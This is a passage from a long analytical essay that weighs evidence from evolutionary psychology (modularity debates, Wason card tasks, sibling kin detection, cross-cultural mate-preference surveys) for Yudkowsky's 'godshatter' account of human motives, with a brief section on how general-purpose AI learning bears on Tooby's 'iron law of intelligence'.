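If people help their relatives roughly as Hamilton's rule requires, their genes must contribute something, because the information they would need isn't in their surroundings. Experiments would have to show whether people do behave this way. It is also unclear how much the genes would have to contribute. A single inborn response to growing up with someone, which made that person both dear and sexually uninteresting, would handle much of what a hunter-gatherer needs to get right about relatives. Humans can also tell each other about dangers such as snakebites, so they are less limited than mice by what one individual can learn in a lifetime.

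The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a mind can have inborn information without having many specialised devices. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his objection, a mind might instead have a few general problem-solvers that draw on a library of specialised programs. Evidence that people are born wary of snakes would fit either kind of mind. Cosmides and Tooby also allow that parts of the mind may be general, so long as these sit among specialised mechanisms that have domain-specific procedures or "operate over domain-specific representations".

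Samuels' library, in which a general mechanism consults stored entries, is a serious rival to the view that people think with many specialised mechanisms. It makes much less difference to the godshatter account, because a mind with one general mechanism could still have a great many desires. Suppose the library contains an instruction to avoid sex with anyone the person grew up with, and the person feels an urge to follow it and does so. The person then has that motive, whether it comes from a specialised mechanism or from an entry in the library.

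### Too many possibilities

The third argument concerns time. Cosmides and Tooby define a truly general system as one with no built-in content to suggest which facts matter or which actions are worth considering. It must therefore evaluate every alternative it can describe, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. They give no figures for this growth.

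Suppose that a forager can notice twenty yes-or-no features of a plant, such as whether it is red, whether it is bitter and whether it grows in the shade. The number of distinguishable kinds of plant is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

If foods differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible kinds. A forager who assumes nothing about which features matter learns about only one kind from each meal, so at three meals a day she would need about 957 years to try them all. With ten more features, she would need nearly a million years. If she has an inborn tendency to pay attention only to bitterness, smell and colour, she has just $2^3 = 8$ kinds to try and, provided none of them kills her, can finish in under three days.

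The calculation shows that a learner has to assume something. It doesn't show that the assumption has to be about plants. Suppose that the forager has no inborn ideas about food at all, but always begins by guessing that each feature adds or removes a fixed amount of harm, whatever the other features are. If $x_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, she is assuming that

$$\text{harm} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

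There are now only 21 unknown numbers. She can find them with 21 meals, one of a plant with none of the features and one of each plant with a single feature. At three meals a day, that takes a week. The guess will sometimes be wrong, for instance about a plant that is poisonous only when it is both red and bitter. But she could use the same kind of guess to learn about predators, weather or neighbours. A preference for simple rules, or an expectation that similar things have similar effects, can also reduce the possibilities without being specific to one domain.

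Samuels raised a related objection to Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who wrote the fullest defence of massive modularity. Carruthers argued that a mechanism can finish its work in reasonable time only if it cannot access some of the mind's information. Samuels replied that the time depends on how much information the mechanism actually examines, not how much it could. Someone looking up a number in a telephone directory can turn to any page but needs to open only a few.

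The argument from combinatorial explosion is the weakest of the three because it rules out only a learner with no assumptions. It doesn't show whether the mind has many specialised expectations or a few good general ones.

### General intelligence and unfamiliar problems

Proponents of massive modularity also have to explain how people deal with things for which selection could not have prepared them, such as algebra and aeroplanes. In a passage that Pietraszewski and Wertz reproduce, Chiappe and Gardner object that we can't count on a new situation resembling something an existing module evolved to handle, and that sometimes "we actually have to think about a problem". Pietraszewski and Wertz see the confusion of levels in that "we", as though a little person stepped in whenever the mechanisms failed. But the objection can be made without the little person. Some mechanism must be able to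 combine information from any part of the mind into a plan that no ancestor ever needed, and such a mechanism is general in the disputed sense.

Fodor raised a similar worry in 2000. If every part of the mind accepts only one kind of input, something has to send each input to the right part, and that sorter must be able to handle every kind of input. H. Clark Barrett answered that no sorter would be needed if specialised mechanisms posted their results in a shared workspace, where each of the others could pick out whatever fitted it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. This answers Fodor's routing problem but doesn't explain how people combine ideas from different domains into a single thought. Carruthers suggested that they do this through language.

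People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that a general ability lies behind them all. Defenders of modules can reply that modules share parts, so anyone whose shared parts work well will do well on all kinds of test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both interpretations without endorsing either.

Another doubt concerns how so many mechanisms could have evolved. Carruthers argued that selection can build a complex system only if it can change one part without disturbing the rest. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied that many traits aren't separable in this way. Humans have two lungs because the body develops symmetrically, and selection could not easily change the number of lungs without changing anything else. They think the growth of different brain areas is also linked, which would make it harder for selection to tune hundreds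 of mental mechanisms one by one.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can improvise solutions to new problems. They call this ability improvisational intelligence, in contrast to the dedicated intelligence of a mechanism that solves one kind of problem, and they describe its evolution as a profound puzzle. They tentatively propose that it came from bundling more and more specialised mechanisms together, with extra machinery to keep track of when and where a piece of information is true.

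Yudkowsky's account doesn't require Tooby and Cosmides to be right that the mind is specialised all the way through. Premise 4, in which general reasoning serves older motives, is closer to the position of Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, who argued in 2005 that general intelligence evolved because it helped people to pursue inborn goals in unfamiliar conditions. If Chiappe and MacDonald are right, Tooby and Cosmides are wrong about complete specialisation, but this does very little damage to the godshatter account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, compelling general arguments for massive modularity "are hard to come by". That seems fair as a judgement about thought, but the case for several inborn standards of success is stronger than it suggests.

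### Tooby's iron law and the machines of 2026

Tooby and Cosmides also drew support from the failures of artificial intelligence. In 1992, they cited the "still unsuccessful effort" to build machines that could approach human speech and understanding as a sign of how intricate the human language faculty must be. Two years later, they wrote that the ordinary problems of Pleistocene life "would defeat any modern artificial intelligence system". This was reasonable evidence at the time, because clever people had tried for decades to get language out of general principles and failed, which suggested that it might be impossible.

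Tooby (2015) stated the point as a law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, a short essay for Edge: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He concluded that there was no "master algorithm for general intelligence" to discover, and that intelligence would not simply appear once computers had enough transistors. Engineers would have to do what evolution did and combine "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one area and hopeless elsewhere. They would also have to write translations between these programs and rules for which should take over when. Tooby had learned how hard those rules are to get right when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and his terror of falling conflicted with the need to keep moving towards safety.

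This has failed as a forecast about engineering. The leading AI systems of late 2026 come from general-purpose learning. A single procedure adjusts a large neural network's initially random settings billions of times so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Further training then reinforces useful answers and successful actions. The procedure is the same for every kind of text, and nobody writes a separate program for grammar or chemistry. These systems converse fluently, write software and prove new theorems. They improved in large part because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data, the approach that Tooby blamed on a delusion about the nature of intelligence. They are still uneven and can fail at things most people find easy, but they have improved at a great many subjects at once, which is the opposite of what the iron law predicts.

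The law holds for a learner that has to face every conceivable problem, for the same reason that no cue is useful across all possible environments. But real-world problems share a lot of structure, and a learner that can find this structure may be good at very many of them.

The success of language models refutes the claim that a general learner could not, even in principle, cope with so many possibilities, but it does not show that children learn in the same way. A language model trains on many thousands of times more words than a child hears, so its success leaves open whether a child could learn from so few without inborn help. People also wrote those words, so a model can learn that snakes are dangerous from the reports of people who were afraid of them. If that fear was inborn, the model's training data already contains results of natural selection, and training does not have to repeat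 the process. And since evolution had to start from the brains of earlier animals, the existence of another route to intelligence is no evidence that evolution took it.

The success of these systems is least relevant to the argument about standards of success. A neural network's developers choose its training objective, and the network learns whatever raises its score. A single objective, predicting text, was enough for learning about food, courtship and predators, so knowledge of many domains evidently doesn't require a separate standard for each. But knowing about courtship is different from wanting a mate. Tooby thought motivation was the main difference between animals and the AI of 2015, which he called "only trivially motivated". He also thought it would be insane to build machines with desires and the ability to act on them. Companies now train AI agents to pursue goals through long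 series of actions, and must decide what to reward. Natural selection determined what animals find rewarding, and the success of general-purpose learning doesn't show how many different rewards it gave them.

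## Experimental evidence for evolved reasoning and motives

In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015), Tooby and Cosmides write that the view of the mind as a blank slate regularly fails when researchers test it. They cite work including Cosmides's research on reasoning about exchange, a study of how people recognise their siblings, and David Buss's survey of what men and women want in a partner. These studies don't all support the godshatter account equally, because Premise 3 is about motives and the most famous of the experiments are about reasoning.

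### Finding cheats with four cards

In the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether any of them breaks a rule. In one version, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a D must have a 3 on its back. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule, but most people choose D alone, or D and 3. When the rule is "if P then Q", most people don't check the card that shows not-Q.

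People do much better with some other rules. If the rule is that people drinking beer must be over 20, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists usually attributed this to familiarity, since everyone has heard of under-age drinking. Cosmides thought that the rule worked because it is a social contract, in which a person may take a benefit only after giving something up or meeting some other requirement. Exchange cannot evolve unless individuals can spot those who take without giving, so she expected natural selection to have produced a mental procedure for detecting cheats. This procedure would lead people to check whoever took the benefit and whoever had not met the requirement, even where logic required other cards.

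Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this idea with rules that no Harvard student could have met before, such as "If a man eats cassava root, then he must have a tattoo ..." In one story, cassava root is an aphrodisiac reserved for married men, and a tattoo shows that a man is married. In another, men with tattoos simply live where cassava grows. Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct cards are then the tattooed man and the man eating something else. But only the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava could be cheating, and their cards are not-P and Q, a combination that people almost never choose.

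Twenty-four students took part in each experiment, and each student solved four problems. Experiments 1 and 2 used the standard order, and Experiments 3 and 4 used the switched order. Experiments 1 and 3 presented the exchange as a law, while Experiments 2 and 4 presented it as a private bargain. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each pair of cards.

| Problem and cards counted | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
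|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange: the possible cheats | 75 | 71 | 67 | 75 |
| Unfamiliar rule, no exchange: the logical answer | 21 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Abstract rule: the logical answer | 25 | 29 | 12 | 33 |
| Familiar rule about transport: the logical answer | 46 | 38 | 50 | 58 |

Exchange helped more than familiarity, which helped a little. The switched rules also make it hard to argue that stories about exchange just help people think logically. Of the 48 students who saw a switched rule, 34 chose the possible cheats and only one chose the logically correct pair. However, the samples were small, and in Experiments 3 and 4 the exchange rules' lead over the transport rule was not statistically significant.

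Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto published an influential objection in 1995. In their view, people treat the rule as they would any remark. They follow its most obvious implications until they reach one that seems worth knowing, then pick the cards that bear on it. "If P then Q" usually brings to mind things that are both P and Q, so subjects should do better when the experimenter makes "P without Q" easy to think of and worth looking for. Cheating, on this account, is just one case of P without Q that people care about. Sperber and his colleagues wrote problems that met these conditions but involved no exchange, including one about a machine that had been misprinting cards. On some of these problems, more than half of the subjects answered correctly.

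Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby answered in 2000 that ordinary comprehension may handle most rules, but that a specialised procedure takes over when a rule concerns its subject matter. Sperber and Girotto disagree in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, arguing that researchers relied so heavily on the four-card selection task that the hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested". Someone told to look for cheats only needs to know what a cheat is and separate the people who might be one from those who couldn't be. This takes no special skill with conditional rules, and it works just as well when the rule is reversed.

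In *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd (1999) defended another rival explanation, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak's proposal that people learn a general pattern for permissions from ordinary experience: to do A, you must first satisfy condition B. Cosmides replied that only permissions with the structure of an exchange produce the effect, and that satisfying a condition is a way of paying a cost. Lloyd's counterexample is the rule that blood donors must be HIV-negative, which is a condition but not a cost. The married man's tattoo in the cassava story isn't a payment to anyone for the cassava either.

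Lloyd also draws on experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, who found in 1992 that recognising a rule as an exchange was not enough for people to reason well about it. In one problem, the rule was that hikers who stay overnight in a mountain cabin must bring firewood. People did very well when they took the role of a guard trying to catch freeloaders, and much worse when they took the role of an observer who only wanted to know whether the rule existed. The result differs from what Cosmides had predicted about social contracts, but it strengthens the idea that people are good at looking for cheats.

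Cosmides, H. Clark Barrett and Tooby responded to the permission theories in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2010). In their experiments, people found violations much less reliably when the rule-breaker would not benefit, did not mean to break the rule, or was in a situation that made cheating difficult, even though the rule was still about what people may do. A patient known as R.M., who had brain damage, was poor at finding cheats but much better at finding people who had ignored a safety precaution. If people used a single learned pattern to reason about all permissions, it is not obvious why brain damage would impair one ability so much more than the other.

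Even so, people could learn from years of dealing with one another to watch for deliberate cheats rather than absent-minded ones. Cosmides says that her experiments did not test how the procedure develops. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* goes further, claiming that the results as a whole rule out "every alternative hypothesis we know of". This goes too far as a claim about origins. Lloyd is right that Cosmides used evolutionary theory to fill a gap in the evidence, and that Cosmides and Tooby were wrong to treat the lack of explicit teaching as a sign that people don't learn the skill. Young monkeys and apes learn complicated social skills with very little instruction.

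At most, the selection task is evidence of a specialised way of reasoning. The students could identify the cassava thieves without being angry with them, wanting them punished, or wanting anything else. A desire to punish cheats would belong on Yudkowsky's list, but the task doesn't measure it.

### One estimate of kinship, two motives

The study of siblings is about motives, and the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* describes it as an example of "a computational approach to motivation".

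Earlier evidence on incest avoidance came from unusual upbringings, such as those of the kibbutz children. In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her as their son's future wife, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than others. But birth and divorce records measure desire only indirectly, and neither case involved real siblings. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, questioned more than 600 people, most of them around twenty, about their actual siblings.

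Nobody can see relatedness, so a mechanism that responds to it must use cues. Lieberman and her colleagues proposed two. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which was very good evidence among foragers that the baby was your sibling. Only older siblings can have this cue, since the younger ones were not there to see it. The other is the number of years you lived together before adulthood. Lieberman and her colleagues suggest that the brain turns these cues into a single quantity for each familiar person, the kinship index, which affects both how much you will do for that person and how repellent you find the idea of sex with them. In simplified form, if $t$ is the number of years together,

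$$K = \begin{cases} K_{\text{high}} & \text{if you saw your mother care for the baby} \\ f(t) & \text{if you did not} \end{cases}$$

where $f(t)$ rises with $t$. By their estimate, it takes 14 to 18 years of living together to raise the index as high as the sight of your mother with the baby.

To measure altruism, the researchers asked people how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. To measure sexual aversion, they asked how disgusting people would find sexual acts with a particular brother or sister. They also asked people to rank 19 wrongs, two of which involved incest between a brother and sister who were strangers to them.

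When people had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a baby, years together correlated with altruism (0.41), moral opposition to incest (0.38), a ranking of disgust (0.33) and men's disgust ratings (0.24). Women's disgust ratings were nearly all at the top of the scale. Years together accounted for about 17% of the variation in altruism in this group. When people had seen their mother with the baby, the same four correlations were 0.05, −0.01, −0.10 and −0.18, so extra years made no detectable difference.

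Because older siblings can have both cues, they provide a test of which one matters more. In 128 pairs of a person and a younger sibling, altruism had a correlation of 0.32 with seeing the mother and 0.24 with years together. But the two cues also went together, with a correlation of 0.66. The standard formula for removing the effect of one cue from the other gives, for years together,

$$\frac{0.24 - (0.66)(0.32)}{\sqrt{(1-0.66^2)(1-0.32^2)}} \approx 0.04$$

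The same calculation for seeing the mother leaves 0.22. Years together add almost nothing once the better cue is available.

The main reason to believe in a kinship index is that one cue makes the other irrelevant, for both generosity and disgust. If each cue acted separately on each motive, their effects should add up. The simplest explanation is that the brain combines the cues first and then uses the result to set both motives.

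According to UC Santa Barbara's press release, the researchers say that people's feelings about siblings and incest are not "primarily a result of socialization by parents or peers", even though parents tell children to be kind to their sisters and teach them that incest is wrong. They have some good evidence for this. The number of years people had lived with a sibling predicted their feelings better than whether they believed the sibling was a blood relative, even for step- and adoptive siblings. Years with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted moral opposition to incest, but years with a sibling of the same sex did not. This makes it less likely that stable or religious families explain the result.

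That comparison doesn't completely rule out upbringing. A boy with a sister at home may hear more about modesty than a boy with a brother, and for longer if they live together longer. But it is hard to see why such lessons would stop mattering for children who had watched their mother with the baby. Similarly, simple familiarity might explain why people grow fond of those they live with, and even why they stop finding them attractive, but not why the number of years together matters so much less for older siblings.

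Lieberman and her colleagues also argue that a child could not learn which cues indicate kinship, because checking them would require already knowing who its kin are. The argument is unconvincing because parents tell children who their siblings are. The finding that people's beliefs about kinship matter less than years of living together is better evidence that kin detection evolved.

The study also has weaknesses. Nobody recorded what the children saw. Instead, Lieberman and her colleagues counted the cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling since its birth and was certain they shared a biological mother, so the measure depends partly on belief. Only 26 of the 128 older-sibling pairs lacked the cue, and many of those presumably came from unusual families. The results on moral opposition come from 47 people in one group and 27 in the other. Lieberman and her colleagues accept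 that the true cues might be others that are closely correlated with the ones they measured.

Even with these doubts, this is the best of the three bodies of evidence for premise 3. The aversion to sex with a particular person looks very much like a specialised motive, because it grows stronger with years of sharing a home and largely does not depend on beliefs about who that person's parents are. It is also the kind of motive the godshatter account requires. Inbreeding and shared genes are the reason it exists, but people can feel the same love for an adopted brother and the same disgust at the thought of sex with him. If the model is right, though, the two motives share one mechanism for judging kinship, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of motives.

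### What men and women say they want

David Buss's research on how people choose partners has far larger samples but is weaker evidence. Buss reasoned that a woman must invest at least a pregnancy in each child, so selection should have made women care more than men about a partner's resources. He expected men to care more than women about signs of fertility, such as youth and good looks. For *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), he collected answers from 10,047 people in 37 samples across 33 countries. Women rated good financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the samples, and men rated good looks as more important than women did in 34. Men wanted a younger spouse and women an older one, and Buss checked these preferences against actual ages at marriage in 27 countries.

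For decades, researchers argued about these results mostly by reanalysing Buss's own data. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, collected new answers in person from 14,399 people, who described an ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers registered their analysis plan before carrying it out. Women's ideal partner averaged 5.48 for financial prospects and men's averaged 5.11, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. For attractiveness, men's ideal partner averaged 5.85 and women's averaged 5.56, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations.

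Buss's pattern held, but the differences were small. If ratings in each sex follow a bell curve of the same width, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen woman rates financial prospects higher than a randomly chosen man does about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gap in financial preferences ranged from 0.12 in Spain to 0.56 in China, where women valued attractiveness slightly more than men did. Both sexes cared more about kindness, intelligence and health than about money or looks.

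Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed the best-known alternative explanation in 1999. They argued that men's strength and women's pregnancies lead societies to divide work between the sexes, and that the better-paid and more powerful roles go to men. A woman with little chance of earning much has good reason to want a husband who does. On this view, the gap should shrink as women become more equal, and Eagly and Wood found some sign of this in Buss's data.

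Newer data give little support to the idea that sex differences in mate preferences are smaller in more equal countries. Walter and colleagues found that couples were closer in age in more equal countries, but equality did not reliably predict the sex differences in preferences for money or looks. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of smaller differences in more equal countries, among 3,073 people in 36 countries. Some of Buss's colleagues had made an evolutionary prediction that people would value looks, health and intelligence more where infectious disease is common, but Walter and colleagues found no robust effect of disease either.

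These surveys also rely on what people say they want. A 2025 study by Paul Eastwick and colleagues compared the stated preferences of more than 10,000 people in 43 countries with how they rated partners and potential partners. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, and men underestimated it. Both sexes underestimated how much looks mattered to them, women especially. So part of the gap between the sexes may reflect what people believe about their own desires. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues have since published data on 117,293 people in 175 countries, in *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences* (2025), but a larger survey of stated preferences cannot show whether those beliefs are accurate.

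Buss and his successors have established a widespread pattern in what people say they want in a mate. Specialised motives would produce this pattern and may well be part of the explanation, but it could also come from similar desires in both sexes and different circumstances. Because those circumstances are nearly universal too, the universality of the pattern is weaker evidence for specialised motives. This research also has no result comparable to the finding on siblings, where years of living together made no difference if the older sibling had seen their mother caring for the younger one as a baby.

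### Buller's alternative explanations

In *Adapting Minds* (2005), David Buller accepts that minds evolved but argues that other explanations fit the program's best-known behavioural findings at least as well. He says the card experiments compare two different kinds of rule. A description of what tattooed men eat is false if one of them eats something else, whereas a law stays in force when people break it, so looking for lawbreakers is a different and easier task. This was a good criticism of the 1989 comparisons, but the 2010 experiments largely answer it, because people did much worse with some laws than with others.

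Buller also argues that studies of women's preference for high-status men relied too much on well-off women, who may just have wanted men of their own class. That could explain why these women wanted high earners, but not why women value a partner's earnings more than men do, since men of the same class would have the same reason to value them. The newer surveys also included people who weren't students. Where the researchers kept records, nearly half of the participants in the 45-country study came from the wider community.

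Buller is more persuasive on jealousy. In 1992, Buss and his colleagues asked American students whether they would be more upset if a partner had sex with someone else or fell in love with someone else. About 60% of the men chose sex, compared with 17% of the women. Buss inferred that men have a mechanism that protects them from raising another man's child. But when researchers asked German men the same question, fewer than a third chose sex. Buller suggests that both sexes have the same jealousy, which responds to whatever threatens the relationship, and that men and women differ in what they believe infidelity means. German men still chose sex more often than German women did, but both explanations predict this, so the forced choice can't distinguish a difference in motives from a difference in beliefs.

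Buller's criticism of the research on stepchildren is weaker. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that parental love is a specialised motive directed mainly at one's own children, and that stepchildren are therefore at greater risk of harm. Buller replied that officials may suspect stepfathers more readily and mistake abuse by genetic parents for accidents. In Daly and Wilson's Canadian data, however, stepfathers beat small children to death at about 120 times the rate of genetic fathers. If missed cases alone explained this gap, officials would have to miss more than 99% of the fatal beatings by genetic fathers. A better objection is that violent men may be more likely to become stepfathers, which would explain some of the gap.

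Edouard Machery and H. Clark Barrett argued in a 2006 review that Buller's critique fails altogether. That is too generous to evolutionary psychology, at least on jealousy. But showing that another explanation is possible does not make it more likely, and Buller sometimes demands much stronger evidence from evolutionary psychologists than he offers for his alternatives.

### Smith's matching problem

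In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), the philosopher Subrena Smith raises a problem more basic than disputes over particular findings. Smith argues that to explain someone's behaviour today by an ancestral adaptation, researchers would have to show that a certain mechanism produces the behaviour now, that ancestors had a mechanism that did the same job, that the modern mechanism descends from the ancestral one, and that selection favoured the ancestral one because it did that job. Smith calls this the matching problem. Because minds leave no fossils and similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, Smith concludes that nobody can make the match and that evolutionary psychology, as the Santa Barbara group practises it, is impossible.

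The psychologist Robert Kurzban offered one possible reply in 2013, when he responded to similar doubts. Biologists had discovered tiny interlocking gears in the legs of a jumping insect and concluded from images alone that the gears evolved to synchronise the legs, without studying the genes for the gears or measuring the insects' fitness. Kurzban asked why psychologists may not also infer function from design.

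Biologists can sometimes observe a mechanism directly. Louise Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014) point out in *From computers to cultivation* that psychologists infer both the mechanism and its function from behaviour. They cite a simulation of a small circuit that controls a rhythm in the lobster's gut, in which more than 400,000 different settings produced virtually the same rhythm. If human brains are like this, similar behaviour in two people is poor evidence that they have the same circuit, let alone that they share it with a forager of 100,000 years ago. Evolutionary psychologists can answer that they are describing what the brain computes, not how its cells are wired. This doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because selection can only act on a computation through the physical brain that performs it.

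Even so, Smith asks for too much. Nobody doubts that our ancestors' hearts pumped blood and that ours descend from theirs, even though no fossil shows an ancestral heart at work. Biologists infer this partly from other living animals, and psychologists can sometimes do the same. Many species treat relatives differently from strangers, and familiarity helps some monkeys and apes to recognise their kin. It would be strange if humans had lost every such mechanism and then acquired the same behaviour in some other way. David Buss and several colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin make a more general defence in *Evolutionary psychology hypotheses are testable and falsifiable* (2026). Their claim holds for the kinship study, which might easily have found that years together predicted nothing. But an evolutionary hypothesis can correctly predict present behaviour and still be wrong about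 the past.

The matching problem is more serious for more detailed claims. It is quite safe to say that something inherited made ancestral humans less interested in sex with the people they grew up with, but much less safe to say that they had a kinship index with the same two inputs, used in the same order. The godshatter account needs only the simpler kind of claim, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on selection having put a desire in the brain, not on how the brain computes it. But premise 3 requires many claims of that kind, and researchers have to support each one separately. Tooby and Cosmides list twenty concepts that they think selection built into the mind, from "cheater" to "snake", and add "perhaps thousands of others". For most of those, nobody has done anything like the kinship study.

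## What the godshatter account takes from Tooby and Cosmides

Yudkowsky first drew on Tooby and Cosmides five years before the godshatter essay, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper about building AI. He tried to work out what general intelligence consists of, and placed the question within Tooby and Cosmides's Integrated Causal Model. This was their name for a social science that traces behaviour and culture back to evolved mental mechanisms, and those mechanisms back to selection. They contrasted it with what they called the Standard Social Science Model, in which the mind is a general-purpose learner and nearly all of its content comes from culture.

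Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had picked up blank-slate assumptions from the social sciences, and that this partly explained why AI had disappointed people for fifty years. He called one symptom "physics envy", the search for a single simple principle from which all of intelligence would follow. He illustrated the damage with Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired its design, but almost nobody had reused it. He suspected the field had treated Eurisko as a failed theory of intelligence when it could have been a useful component. He countered physics envy by quoting Tooby and Cosmides, who wrote that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build on simple and general principles.

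Even in 2002, Yudkowsky did not fully agree with Tooby and Cosmides. Most of their mechanisms deal with a particular problem of ancestral life, such as cheats or snakes, whereas he was more interested in parts that do a job inside the mind, such as forming concepts. He compared these parts to the heart, which is specialised for supplying the body with oxygen, not for running down prey. He later described the paper as an incomplete reply to Tooby and Cosmides, who he thought had gone slightly too far in rejecting the blank slate.

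The complaint about simplicity has held up poorly, for the same reason as Tooby's iron law. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky observed that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them in two years, and that this is what happens "when you improve and simplify the architecture". General-purpose learning has since done the same for language and mathematics. There is a hint of why in the 2002 paper, where Yudkowsky granted that people could train a neural network on any problem easy enough for the available computing power. He meant this as a limitation, but the available computing power has since grown enormously.

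Yudkowsky's own later criticism of the paper was different. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he writes that he thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, who had seen the draft online, pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposed AI looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. He later saw this as an excuse, like assuming that a flying machine needs feathers because one has only seen birds fly. He gave up the argument after he started to think of natural selection and human planning as examples of an "optimization process", which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes.

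That criticism is about getting from humans to machines and doesn't dispute his account of human evolution. The biology in the godshatter essay is largely borrowed, but the picture of selection as an optimizer whose aim was not copied into the minds it produced seems to be Yudkowsky's own. He writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that evolution's criterion "did not successfully quine", a quine being a program that prints its own code.

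The most visible borrowing is the sentence about adaptation-executers. It opens and closes the November 2007 post of that name, as reproduced by Read the Sequences, and the post ends with a reference to Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 chapter. Yudkowsky applied the idea in another essay, *Evolutionary Psychology*, which MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutionary Psychology* dates to the same day. The essay follows a couple from a bar to a hotel. The man uses a condom because he wants sex and doesn't want children. The couple aren't thinking about reproduction and don't conceive a child, and the main effect of the evening is to keep the bar, the hotel and the condom manufacturer in business.

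### Why complex adaptations should be universal

Yudkowsky also adopted a more technical argument for why all humans should have the same mental equipment. It comes from Tooby and Cosmides's *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). He used it briefly in the 2002 paper and devoted an essay to it in June 2008. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, but sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anybody would end up with the full set.

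Yudkowsky supplied the numbers. In the 2002 paper he imagined an eye that needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in 20% of people. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he imagined an adaptation with six parts, each depending on a gene that 10% of people have. The chances of getting a complete set are

$$0.2^5 = \frac{1}{3{,}125} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1^6 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

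The rarity of the complete set also weakens selection for each gene. Selection favours a gene according to how well its carriers do on average, and someone who carries one of the six genes has only a $0.1^5$ chance, or one in 100,000, of carrying the other five. Even if the finished adaptation doubled a person's number of children, each gene's average advantage would be only 0.001%.

Complex adaptations exist, so they must have evolved some other way, most obviously one gene at a time. Gene A is useful by itself and spreads to nearly everyone. Gene B, which works only alongside A, can then spread because almost every body it enters already has A. Yudkowsky compares A to cold weather, which has to be reliable for a fur coat to be an advantage. Other genes are part of a gene's environment too. By the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, everyone has some version of it. He concludes that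 Einstein and the village idiot must have nearly the same brain design, and that there can be no X-Men.

Sex is the best illustration Tooby and Cosmides give. A woman's reproductive system requires the coordinated action of thousands of genes. Both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both the female and male designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs, every child would inherit a random portion of each set and develop into something in between, unable to reproduce as either.

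Tooby and Cosmides explain the genetic differences between people as a defense against parasites. A disease-causing microbe can go through close to a million generations within one human lifetime, which gives it time to adapt to its host's proteins. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, so their parasites are less well adapted to each child. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would find the houses identical, but termites that had eaten the wooden one could not eat the other two.

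Psychologists often look for genetic influence by measuring heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. The heritability of the number of legs people are born with is about zero, because practically everyone has the genes for two. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect the most important adaptations to show little heritability, and they suspect that most heritable differences in personality are noise or side effects. A study showing that some people are born more anxious than others would not be evidence for or against anxiety itself being an adaptation.

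### Objections to the universality argument

Yudkowsky writes that A has to be nearly universal before there is substantial selection for B. A commenter on his post pointed out that this is too strong. Suppose that B gives its bearers 5% more offspring when they also have A, and does nothing otherwise. If A is present in 20% of people, B's average advantage is

$$0.2 \times 5\% = 1\%$$

which is a fifth of the full benefit and still plenty for selection to work with. If that 1% stayed constant, B would go from one person in a thousand to half the population in about 690 generations, compared with about 140 at the full 5%. B could even do some harm when A is missing, as long as it cost those bearers less than 1.25% of their offspring.

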